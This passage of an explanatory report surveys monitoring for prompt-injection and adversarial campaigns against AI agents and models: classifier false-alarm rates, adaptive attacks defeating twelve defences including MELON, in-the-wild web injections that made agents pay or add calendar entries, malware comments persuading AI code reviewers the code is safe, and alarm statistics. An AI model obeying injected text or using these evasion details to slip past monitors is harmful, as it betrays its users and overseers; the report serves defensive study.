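For p = 0.301 and three outputs, the formula gives 66%, close to the measured 69.1%. Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a long task. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of ordinary emails, but by the same formula, an agent that read 50 of them would have a 45% chance of at least one false alarm.

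Tests on ordinary text also did not reveal how often classifiers raise false alarms on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages but 66.9% of the outputs in τ-bench, another agent test, whose tools return structured data. The classifiers that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo tended to raise many on τ-bench too, so a vendor can learn a lot from testing on any realistic set of tool outputs.

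Other classifiers did much better. Wolf Defender would have stopped 3.1% of the AgentDojo tasks, and Horizon-Labs would have stopped none. The two versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged at most 0.6% of the outputs, but Prompt Guard has a poor record at catching attacks.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Some of the defences guard against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers from a model, and the others guard against prompt injection. Work on image detectors by Carlini and Florian Tramèr, another member of the team, led to similar doubts.

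The researchers used several kinds of attack and chose the ones they thought most likely to succeed against each defence. In the automated attacks, a program proposed a text, measured how close the text came to working, and used the result to improve the next attempt. They also held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

| Type of defence | Examples | Result of the adaptive attacks |
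|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Success above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Success of 96–100% |
| Separate text classifiers | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Success above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; up to 95% success against MELON |

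The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. The earlier tests mostly reused fixed lists of known attacks or ran general attack programs not adapted to the defence. MetaSecAlign, for example, let through 2% of AgentDojo's standard attacks but 96% of the adaptive attacks.

The results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro show what the text classifiers contributed. The automated attack could make up to 800 attempts per case, and the last column excludes cases where it never succeeded.

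| Classifier | User tasks completed | Success of a standard attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Median attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PromptGuard barely hindered either users or attackers. PIGuard stopped the standard attack completely and some of the adaptive ones, but it also cut the number of tasks the agent completed by about half. Nasr and colleagues explain that many successful attack texts resembled ordinary office notes. A classifier that saw only the text couldn't flag them without also flagging a lot of harmless material.

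The automated attack had one major advantage in these tests because it received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial service might not reveal. But three of the four classifiers are openly available, so an attacker could get their scores from a private copy, as with the copied models discussed earlier. The human contestants received less feedback and still beat every challenge. On 29 cases that both the contestants and the automated attack tried, at least one contestant succeeded every time, while the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time.

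The agents used models from 2025, and newer ones may resist attacks better. Even in 2025, the differences between models were large. With no classifier, the standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, though the adaptive one succeeded 75% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that text classifiers are useful against careless attackers but can't be the main defence. That seems right, and it leaves a role for detectors that look for similar queries when attackers test their attempts on a provider's hosted model. The automated attack varied its wording, language and format a great deal, so a detector that compares wording might not connect the attempts. But every draft has to contain a request for the same final action, so in the example, a provider could look for an account whose agents keep reading different texts about the same calendar entry.

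### Comparing the request with the actions

A monitor can also compare the agent's actions with the user's request. Comparing kettle prices doesn't require a calendar entry, so the monitor can flag the "Teapot Day" call as suspicious without having to recognise the wording of an attack in the page.

MELON, one of the 12 defences, makes this comparison by running the model twice:

1. The agent carries out the user's request as usual, and MELON records its tool calls.
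2. MELON gives the model the same tool outputs but replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarise them.
3. If the model makes one of the same tool calls again, the call probably came from the outputs and not from the user, so MELON raises an alarm.

In the kettle example, the assistant would add the calendar entry in both runs, so MELON would detect it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack from 30% to 0%. The share of user tasks completed fell from 74% to 58%.

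The comparison works only if the injected text has the same effect in both runs. The adaptive attack found texts that affected the first run but not the second. With Llama 3.3 70B, it succeeded 76% of the time even without information about the defence. When the attacker knew how MELON worked, the success rate rose to 95%.

MELON still made some attackers work harder. In one contest challenge, the success rate of texts submitted against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was 11.1% without MELON and 0.4% with it. At those rates, an attacker needs about 250 attempts per success instead of nine, which gives a monitor far more data. With one version of GPT-5, however, the success rate was slightly higher with MELON (2.4%) than without it (1.9%). Each figure comes from a single task and a changing group of contestants, so small differences probably don't mean much.

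Vague requests make it harder to tell whether an action is suspicious. If the woman had asked her assistant to "sort out my weekend", a calendar entry would have been a reasonable step. A monitor also has to check the details of each call, because a page could change only the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment.

A stricter design makes the agent choose its tool calls before it reads any outside text. The kettle assistant would commit to opening three pages and saving a note, so nothing on the pages could make it add a calendar entry. Nasr and colleagues left such systems out of their tests because most of the attacks would certainly have failed. They also note that the design suits only some tasks. An agent can't choose its tool calls in advance if the user tells it to follow the instructions in her manager's latest email.

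### Unusual sequences of tool calls

Agents that do similar jobs tend to call their tools in a similar order, so a monitor can learn which sequences are normal. For example, a vendor with records of many shopping tasks can count what assistants do immediately after opening a page and use the counts to estimate the probability p of each action. The surprise of an action is −log₂(p) bits, which rises as the action becomes rarer.

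| Next action after opening a page | Share of past cases | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Open another page | 60% | 0.7 bits |
| Save a note | 35% | 1.5 bits |
| Finish the task | 4.8% | 4.4 bits |
| Add a calendar entry | 0.2% | 9.0 bits |

An alarm set at 8 bits would catch the "Teapot Day" entry, but it could miss the same harmful step if the assistant had saved the note first. People often make notes about appointments, so perhaps 10% of saved notes lead to a calendar entry. The surprise would then be only 3.3 bits.

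Trained detectors have a similar weakness. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a neural network that examines an agent's trajectory, the record of its steps during a task. On 1,722 test trajectories, the network missed 12 attacks and raised 14 false alarms. In 11 of the 12 misses, the agent either acted on the injected instruction later or followed only part of it, so one or two bad steps were surrounded by normal ones. In nine cases, the tool output marked as the source of the attack contained no readable instruction. A text classifier would have found nothing there, although the test data might also be mislabeled.

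This is a strong result for a benchmark, but as with malware scanners, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. The false positive rate was at least 0.8% (14 in 1,722). If a company's agents did a million tasks a day and attackers hijacked 100 of them, the detector would raise at least 8,100 false alarms, and about 1% of its alarms would be correct. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) lists rare attacks and tools new to the detector among the conditions that standard tests hide.

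*TrajAD* (2026) found that general-purpose language models struggled to recognise agent trajectories that researchers had made abnormal by changing a step in a correct one. The paper's specialised detector did better and can halt an agent before its next step. However, the paper's examples include ordinary mistakes by the agent, so an alarm doesn't necessarily mean that someone has attacked the agent.

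On a laptop, a monitor may be unable to distinguish the agent's actions from the owner's. CrowdStrike, which sells endpoint security, warns that agents can run commands, browse and change files in ways that look just like legitimate use. A monitor inside the agent's software can record which tool call caused an action, while one that watches only the operating system may have to infer it.

### The same hidden text on many devices

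All 200 laptops receive the same sentence from the shop page, so the devices could report a fingerprint of any invisible text. The vendor could then use the fleet methods described earlier to link these reports. Repetition alone isn't suspicious, because every visitor to a popular site receives the same invisible menu labels and descriptions for screen readers.

The vendor can combine the repeated text with the assistants' actions. If 0.2% of page visits normally lead straight to a calendar entry, 200 visits should produce 0.4 entries on average, and twelve would almost never occur by chance. Twelve entries would therefore be strong evidence against the page, even though the other 188 assistants ignored it and no single laptop's data justified an alarm.

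Attackers on the web reuse their texts. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They added pages from two internet-scanning services and confirmed 15,387 injections, 95% of which came from 54 templates.

The vendor would need to count hosts as well as pages, or it could mistake one website's standard footer for a wide campaign. One template appeared on 1,018 hosts, usually once on each, while another appeared 550 times on a single host. Exact fingerprints would also fail if a site reworded the text for each visitor, so comparing the actions that the texts are meant to trigger might work better.

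### What people have found on the web

Most confirmed injections so far have had purposes other than theft. Khodayari and colleagues found that site operators had placed about 81% of the injections in Common Crawl on their own sites. Roughly 4,000 of all the injections were meant to protect the site's content, 3,000 to identify AI visitors and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers don't display.

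The Common Crawl injections were on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. An agent that read 100 random pages a day would encounter one of these pages roughly every three and a half years. A million such agents would together encounter about 800 a day. These estimates are rough because agents don't choose pages at random, and the researchers searched for known phrases, which would miss injections with unfamiliar wording.

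In an April 2026 post, Google reported on its own search of Common Crawl. The company searched for common injection phrases, used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage belonged naturally on the page, and then had people check the results. Most initial matches were harmless, such as articles explaining prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues had the same difficulty and rejected about half of their matches.

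The prompt injections Google found included pranks, instructions to AI summarisers, attempts to improve search rankings and text meant to keep agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and others were meant to make agents delete a user's files. Google considered most of them unsophisticated. Its malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

That increase is hard to interpret because Google gave no counts. A rise from 100 to 132 would be only about two standard deviations, while a rise from 10,000 to 13,200 would almost certainly not be chance. The size of the archive also varies between two and three billion pages a month, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this. The archive leaves out most social media. The finding is reasonable evidence of growing interest among attackers, but it doesn't measure how many agents they have fooled.

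Other companies found attempts with clearer criminal aims. Unit 42 described 12 live cases, including pages designed to make agents buy things or send money. One scam advertisement contained 24 injections aimed at an AI system that reviews advertisements. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a real ad-review system.

In March, Unit 42 listed one of these cases, a site that tried to make agents buy running shoes. In July, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* included it in a group of ten sites, which the security company had linked through the code repositories of a single account. The sites covered subjects from restaurant bookings to visas, so comparing their topics would not have connected them.

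Zscaler also tested one of the group's sites, which told agents to pay $3 for a software licence. Four of 26 language models made the payment in a sandbox with no real money. The test agent had no spending limit and could pay without a person's approval, so an agent with those controls might not have paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but they were larger than $3 and may have come from earlier scams.

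Khodayari and colleagues measured lower success rates for the ordinary injections they collected. In 5,200 trials, the 13 models they tested complied in at most 8% of cases when they received a page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, probably because the model could then tell a hidden comment from the main text. A campaign doesn't need a high rate if the page reaches enough agents, but at such low rates most devices would have no harmful action to report.

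Researchers disagree somewhat about how organised the attackers are. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint thought that templates shared between domains pointed to organised tools. Both observations fit many unskilled people copying from a few sources. The ten linked sites are better evidence of a campaign because they share an account, not just wording.

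Attackers can also reach agents through add-ons. CrowdStrike's *AIDR* describes an attack in early 2026 on ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the agent OpenClaw. Agents that used a poisoned skill received code that secretly sent data out. An endpoint monitor's vendor could link such cases by skill name and version, which are easier to compare than text on a page.

### Scripts that addressed an AI reviewer

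Security companies use language models to examine code, and malware authors have started to put messages to those models in their code. In March 2026, Cloudflare found scripts on its hosting platform that contained thousands of repeated lines, in several languages, telling AI models that the code was safe. Many of the scripts helped users tunnel their traffic through the platform.

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) added similar comments to 100 scripts already known to be malicious or abusive, then tested seven language models as reviewers in 18,400 calls. The models ran in the cloud, but an assistant that checks code on a laptop could face the same trick.

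Without added comments, the models flagged 67.3% of the scripts on average. The average fell to 53.3% when comments made up a very small part of a script. It rose to 99% when they made up a large part, because the models treated so many assurances as a sign of fraud. The original attackers added thousands of lines of comments, which probably made their scripts easier to detect.

Script length may explain part of the fall to 53.3%. A comment takes up a smaller share of a longer script, and the models did badly on long scripts with or without comments. They flagged nearly all of the small files but only 12–18% of the largest, where ordinary library code surrounded the malicious part. There is firmer evidence from one of the cheaper models, whose detection rate fell from 90% to 67% after the researchers added no more than 20 comments.

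Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the model reads the code. This is easy and sensible, because comments don't affect what a program does. The company could also keep the removed comments and search them for repeated text, since the same assurance in hundreds of unrelated scripts would be a good sign of a campaign. The study can't show how often the reviewers would flag honest developers, because every script in it was malicious or abusive.

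### What endpoint products claim to monitor

Security companies have begun to sell monitors for AI software on laptops. CrowdStrike calls its version AIDR, for AI detection and response. According to Techzine's *CrowdStrike Falcon update makes the endpoint the hub for AI security*, it inspects prompts in desktop applications such as ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft Copilot and the programming tool Cursor. It is supposed to detect prompt injections, data leaks and company policy violations as they happen.

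CrowdStrike says the product draws on more than 180 known injection techniques and can contain harmful actions by agents. The company says it also introduced an "AI Kill Switch" in 2026, along with a service in which its staff search for threats for customers. The number of techniques does not measure how often the product detects attacks, and the adaptive attacks on the 12 defences succeeded using only techniques researchers already knew.

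Such a monitor is in a promising position because, on the laptop, it could in principle record the user's request, the page, the tool call and the effect on the machine, and send the vendor a fingerprint of the hidden text. In the kettle example, a product that inspected only the prompt would have found nothing wrong with the woman's question, so a buyer should ask whether a product also checks what the agent reads and does.

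Published measurements of text classifiers suggest that the buyer should also ask for the false alarm rate on tool outputs and the detection rate against attackers who have had time to study the product. The false alarm rate on tool outputs matters because ProtectAI v2 looked excellent on web pages but would have stopped most AgentDojo tasks.

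## Setting the alarm and responding to it

A monitor that rarely makes a mistake on any one device can still raise thousands of false alarms a day across a fleet. Suppose a vendor monitors 10 million devices, and each harmless device has a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm each day. Attackers are targeting 100 of the devices, and the monitor detects 90% of those attacks. The vendor receives about 10,000 false alarms and 90 true ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 comes from a real attack.

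### Why most alarms are false

The odds that an alarm is right depend on how common attacks are as well as on the monitor:

odds = (attacked devices / harmless devices) × (detection rate / false alarm rate)

In the example, an alarm is 900 times as likely on an attacked device as on a harmless one. But harmless devices outnumber attacked ones by about 100,000 to 1, so the odds that a device with an alarm is under attack are only about 0.009 to 1.

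Detecting every attack would add just 10 true alarms a day. Reducing the false alarm rate helps much more, as the table shows. The table's figures use a 90% detection rate throughout, although in practice the monitor would miss more attacks with a stricter threshold.

| Daily false alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
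| 0.01% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 90 | 90% |

Even a very accurate model can give a laptop a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day. This happens if the laptop scans 1,000 files a day and the model wrongly flags one harmless file in a million.

Researchers usually report false-alarm rates per input, which look much better than rates per device. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that a real service might need a lower rate than the 0.1% per query they chose for their image detector, and noted that some earlier research on detecting adversarial inputs had accepted about 5%. Even at 0.1%, a customer who sent 1,000 harmless queries a day would set off about one false alarm daily.

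### What linking alarms gains

The vendor can better distinguish attacks from false alarms by looking for several alarms in one group, such as the devices of one company. A group of 1,000 harmless devices should produce one false alarm a day on average. If the alarms are independent, the chance of ten or more in a day is about one in nine million. The fleet contains 10,000 groups of this size, so chance alone would produce such a cluster about once every two and a half years.

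This only helps if the attacker's targets are in the same group. If ten of them are, there is about a 65% chance that the group will have at least ten alarms that day. If the 100 targets are in 100 different groups, each group gets at most one extra alarm and none stands out. The vendor can group devices in other ways, such as by region or shared program, but every new grouping adds chances for a coincidence. With 100 groupings, a chance cluster would appear about every nine days.

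The bigger problem is that false alarms are often not independent. Suppose that on one day in 1,000, a group receives a software update that triggers false alarms on 5% of its devices. The average false alarm rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.105%. But the update sets off about 50 alarms in that group at once, so the chance of ten or more in a group on a given day rises from one in nine million to about one in 1,000. Across 10,000 groups, the vendor would investigate about ten harmless clusters every day.

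A vendor should therefore set the group threshold from its own records rather than from the formula for independent alarms. Ten thousand groups provide 3.65 million daily counts in a year, enough to measure how often large clusters occur without an attack. The vendor can also check whether devices outside the group raised more alarms after the same update. If they did, the update is probably responsible, although an attacker could start a campaign on the day of an update so that the vendor blames the update for the alarms.

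### The cumulative-sum test

Counting alarms by the day can delay detection, because a campaign may start in the afternoon or continue at a low level for a week. The cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, instead updates a running total of the evidence after every input.

Suppose 1% of a device's scores are normally near the threshold, and the vendor wants to detect a campaign that raises this share to 5%. The test works as follows:

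1. Start with a total of 0.
2. If a score is near the threshold, add ln(0.05 / 0.01), which is 1.61. Such a score is five times as likely during the campaign as in ordinary use.
3. For any other score, add ln(0.95 / 0.99), which is −0.041. These scores are slightly less likely during the campaign.
4. If the total falls below 0, set it back to 0. Without this step, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total that could hide a later attack.
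5. Raise an alarm when the total reaches ln(1,000,000), which is 13.8.

The first few inputs might look like this:

| Input | Near the threshold? | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | −0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| 3 | No | −0.04 | 1.57 |
| 4 | No | −0.04 | 1.53 |
| 5 | Yes | +1.61 | 3.14 |
| 6 | Yes | +1.61 | 4.75 |

About 39 ordinary scores cancel one uncertain score. Normally there are 99 ordinary scores for each uncertain one, so the total keeps returning to 0. During the campaign there are only 19, and the total rises by an average of

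0.05 × 1.61 − 0.95 × 0.041 = 0.041 per input.

Dividing 13.8 by this average, before rounding, gives a delay of about 335 inputs. Individual delays typically vary by about 160 in either direction.

The alarm level also controls how often false alarms occur. If the scores are independent, a level of ln(1,000,000) guarantees an average of at least a million inputs between false alarms. A more exact calculation for this example gives about 70 million. With 10 million devices each receiving 1,000 inputs a day, the guarantee allows an average of up to 10,000 false alarms a day, while the more exact calculation gives about 140.

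Raising the level to ln(1,000,000,000) makes the guaranteed gap 1,000 times as long but increases the average delay only from 335 to about 502 inputs.

Scores on real devices come in bursts, and nine uncertain scores in a row are enough to set off the original alarm. If scores were independent, the chance that nine particular inputs are all uncertain would be one in a billion billion, but a newly installed program with nine similar files could easily set off the alarm. The vendor could count all files from one installation as a single input, though an attacker might then hide many variants in one installer.

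### How a slower campaign delays the alarm

An attacker can mix fewer adversarial inputs into the ordinary traffic. The table shows the average delay for tests designed for different shares of uncertain scores, each with an alarm level of ln(1,000,000). The delays are for a device that receives 1,000 inputs a day, assuming that every adversarial input scores near the threshold.

| Uncertain scores during the campaign | Inputs before the alarm | Time | Adversarial inputs among them |
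|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 335 | 8 hours | 14 |
| 3% | 1,050 | 1 day | 21 |
| 2% | 3,530 | 3.5 days | 36 |
| 1.5% | 12,600 | 13 days | 64 |

The slower attacker has more time and also gets more adversarial inputs through before the alarm, which could decide whether the attack succeeds. The fastest attack in AdvQDet's tests needed 17 queries on average. If all of its queries scored near the threshold, the test might catch the attack at the 5% rate but would probably be too late at 3%.

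The vendor also has to guess the attacker's share of the inputs. If the test is designed for a share of 5% and the true share is 2%, the total tends to fall, and the alarm takes about 20,000 inputs on average instead of 3,530. The vendor can avoid this by running all four tests at once. Raising each alarm level to ln(4,000,000) keeps the guarantee of a million inputs between false alarms and makes each test only about 10% slower.

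Drift causes false alarms. If harmless software changes raise the ordinary share of uncertain scores from 1% to 2%, the test designed for 5% will produce one about every 20,000 inputs, or every 20 days on this device. The vendor therefore has to keep updating its estimate of the ordinary share. But if it updates too quickly, an attacker can gradually make the campaign look ordinary.

Because the test counts uncertain scores, it misses errors that the model makes with high confidence. The same calculation works for other signals, such as queries that closely resemble earlier ones, as long as the vendor knows how common each signal is with and without an attack.

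### Choosing a response

A false alarm does little damage if the vendor only looks more closely, but can do a lot if the vendor disconnects the device. Responses also differ in how much the attacker can learn from them about the detector.

| Response | Harm if the alarm is false | What the attacker can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the query | A user gets no answer | This query set off the detector |
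| Ban the account at once | A user loses the service | The latest query set off the detector |
| Ban the account after a random delay | A user loses the service a little later | One of the recent queries set off the detector |
| Alert an analyst | The analyst loses time | Nothing until the analyst acts |
| Isolate the device | Its owner may be unable to work | Someone has noticed the attack |
| Change the decision rule | The model gets more decisions wrong | Old inputs now receive different verdicts |
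| Retrain the model | The model may learn from bad data | How the new version differs, if the vendor ships it |

Rejecting a query does the least harm to honest users, who can often try again. But attackers can also retry, and Feng and colleagues used rejections to work out how far apart their queries had to be to avoid rejection.

If the service bans the account, the attacker needs a new one after each such lesson. Chen and colleagues suggest banning it either at once or after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker can't be sure which query raised the alarm. But if the service waits for between 1 and 100 further queries, the attacker gets about 50 more answers on average, which could be enough to finish a fast attack. An attacker with 100 accounts could also repeat the experiment and average out the delay to estimate which query raised the alarm to within about three queries.

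Banning accounts is less effective when new ones are cheap to open. Hooda and colleagues cite a defence called SEAT, which can force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to steal one model. That might deter a student, but it would hardly deter the operators of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported.

Alerting an analyst reveals nothing to the attacker at first, but people can't check thousands of alarms. At ten minutes each, the 10,090 alarms in the opening example would take about 210 analysts an eight-hour day. An attacker could make this worse by deliberately setting off false alarms while the real attack continues elsewhere. Analysts should therefore receive alarms in linked groups rather than one at a time.

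#### Isolating devices

Isolation can stop an attacker who already controls a device. But if the vendor isolated every device with an alarm, it would disconnect about 111 healthy devices for each one under attack. This is worthwhile only if isolating an attacked device prevents more than 111 times as much harm as isolating a healthy one causes. That could be true for a server that holds a company's passwords, but probably not for a nurse's laptop during a shift.

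The Symantec patent, *Machine learning adversarial campaign mitigation on a computing device*, allows software to take such actions without a human administrator. It also lists narrower options, including quarantining a single process or blocking one file. These are better choices for a weak alarm because the owner can keep working. Fully automatic isolation would also let an attacker who learned how to set off the alarm disconnect a competitor's machines.

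Isolating a device doesn't fix the model, so the attacker can use the same adversarial input on the next device.

#### Changing the model

A new decision rule can protect every device at once, but a mistake also affects them all. For example, a strong correction applied when there is no campaign would reverse many correct decisions. In the patent's usual sequence, the software corrects the model's decisions before it determines whether the device itself is under attack. It would be safer for the vendor to try the correction on a small random share of devices first and compare their error rates with those of the rest. The correction is at least easy to undo when the campaign ends.

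Retraining takes longer and is harder to undo. It can also give the attacker what they want, as a case in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) suggests. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, regularly updates this public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. In this case, the security company McAfee noticed an unusual increase in reports of one ransomware family. Its researchers found that someone had submitted many versions to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. A tool for altering programs had produced the versions, which shared 74–98% of their code and had the same compile time.

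Some versions wouldn't run, but scanners still classified them as the same ransomware. A vendor that automatically retrained on every new submission might have taught its model to recognise broken files that no victim would receive. ATLAS classifies the incident as poisoning, but the attacker is unknown and the entry gives no measure of damage to any model. The case still supports investigating a sudden increase in submissions before retraining on them.

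The best first steps after a weak alarm are therefore reversible and invisible to the attacker. The vendor can save the relevant inputs before they expire, look for links to other devices and run a slower analysis of the suspicious files. It can then take stronger action on devices where the evidence supports it.

### Query limits and logging in current guidance

The July 2026 release of ATLAS recommends limiting both how fast and how much each user can query a model. MITRE advises operators to combine short-term limits with longer-term quotas and to apply them by user, device, organisation or access key. It also suggests watching for people who get around the limits by spreading requests, changing accounts or using stolen credentials.

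Query limits slow an attacker, which gives a monitor more time but not necessarily more evidence. If each account can send only 100 queries a day, a 1,500-query attack takes one account 15 days, but four accounts sharing the work could finish it in four days. MITRE acknowledges that limits may not stop attacks that need few requests or that run against an offline copy of the model. Limits would also have done little against the July 2026 campaign that OpenAI reported, in which the average account sent four requests in two days.

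MITRE recommends logging the inputs and outputs of deployed models. For agents, operators should also log the intermediate steps, the data and tools the agent used, any installation commands and the agent's identity. An investigator would then have most of what they need to trace an unwanted action to a hidden instruction on a web page. MITRE adds that logging may discourage attackers who want to stay unnoticed, though that seems less likely for attackers using stolen accounts.

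ATLAS treats detection as a separate measure. It recommends checking inputs before the model processes them and looking for patterns of queries associated with attacks. It also recommends withholding confidence scores or making them less precise, and considering a cloud model instead of one on the device. These measures are sensible, but the entries don't give a query limit, an alarm threshold or an acceptable false alarm rate, so operators have to work these out from their own traffic.

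*Input threats*, guidance from the software-security non-profit OWASP, similarly advises operators to combine rate limits with checks for unusual inputs and unwanted series of inputs. It notes that logs help with later investigation as well as detection, but that legal and privacy rules may restrict what operators can keep. It also lists intent among the things that monitoring criteria can identify, which is optimistic, since Echauz and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure intent from an input.

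NIST, the US standards institute, is revising the guidance that Vassilev and colleagues finalized in March 2025 so that it covers agents. NIST (2026) released a draft on 9 November that focuses on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft's stated purpose is to provide a common language for later standards and practice guides. Vendors can therefore expect the final version to help them describe a campaign consistently, but they will probably need later guides or their own measurements to choose alarm settings.

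### What a sound evaluation reports

Vendors choose how to respond to an alarm based on the detector's detection and false alarm rates, so tests that misstate those rates can lead to harmful decisions.

Testers should give the attacker knowledge of the defence and a reason to avoid it, because even a small adaptation can greatly reduce a detector's safety margin. Chen and colleagues changed one setting of an attack to spread its queries farther apart, which raised their average distance from 0.032 to 2.32. A detector that compared pixels had a threshold of about 5.1, so it would still have caught these queries. But the threshold was now only about twice the average distance, down from about 160 times, and a test with the original setting would have missed this. The test report should also state how many accounts and queries the attacker had.

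Detectors of adversarial inputs need testing against adaptive attackers just as much as filters that remove adversarial changes do. MITRE asks for these tests in its entry on filtering inputs but omits them from its entry on detection.

**Realistic harmless traffic.** The test data should include software updates, video frames, nightly builds and other ordinary sources of similar inputs. It should also be large enough to support the claimed false positive rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent harmless inputs, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, so a claim of one in a million requires about three million inputs. These should come from many devices, because three million inputs from ten laptops reveal little about the rest of the fleet.

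Even the unusually large tests by Hooda and colleagues had limits. For PIHA on larger photographs, they measured false positives on 100,000 images and extrapolated to limit the computation needed. They measured detection rates on altered versions of only 100 images. If each image counts as one independent result, a measured detection rate of 90% could mean a true rate from about 83% to 94%.

Developers should train the detector and set its threshold on older data, then test it on newer data. If they instead split the files at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, a campaign that produced 100 variants would have about 80 in the training data and 20 in the test data. The detector could recognise those 20 from their near-copies, so the result would show little about how well it can detect the next campaign. The training data should also contain only the labels that the vendor had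 at the time, since some labels arrive days late.

**Detection before the attack succeeds.** A detector can find every attack without preventing any. The standard attacks on the 2019 image detector, for example, set off many alarms but still succeeded. An evaluation should therefore measure the share of campaigns in which the vendor raises an alarm and responds before the attacker obtains the first working input. For attacks that succeed anyway, it should report how many queries and accounts they needed.

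A vendor also has to test the people and systems that handle the alarm. In July 2026, MITRE added an entry to ATLAS on red teams, which are groups that attack a system with permission. MITRE recommends agreeing in advance when to stop, recording both the attacks and the system's responses, turning confirmed failures into permanent tests, and repeating the exercise when the system changes. For a campaign detector, the exercise could measure the whole delay from the first probe to an effective response, including the hours before someone reads the alarm.
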